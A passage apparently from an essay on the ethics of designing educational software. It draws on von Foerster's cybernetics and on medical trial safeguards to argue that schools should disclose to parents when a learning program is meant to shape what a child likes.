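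Medical researchers take similar precautions when they register a trial's aims in advance and keep assessors from knowing who had which treatment. Those practices don't depend on von Foerster's work, but his approach gives designers a reason to take the same precautions with their own aims, which they might otherwise treat as settled. The judgement that loving geometry is good for a twelve-year-old, while being unable to put down a quiz is bad for her, comes from what people know and believe about children, not from his approach. Maya's parents may dispute that judgement, but they can do so before the lessons begin only if the school tells them that it bought the program partly to change what she likes.
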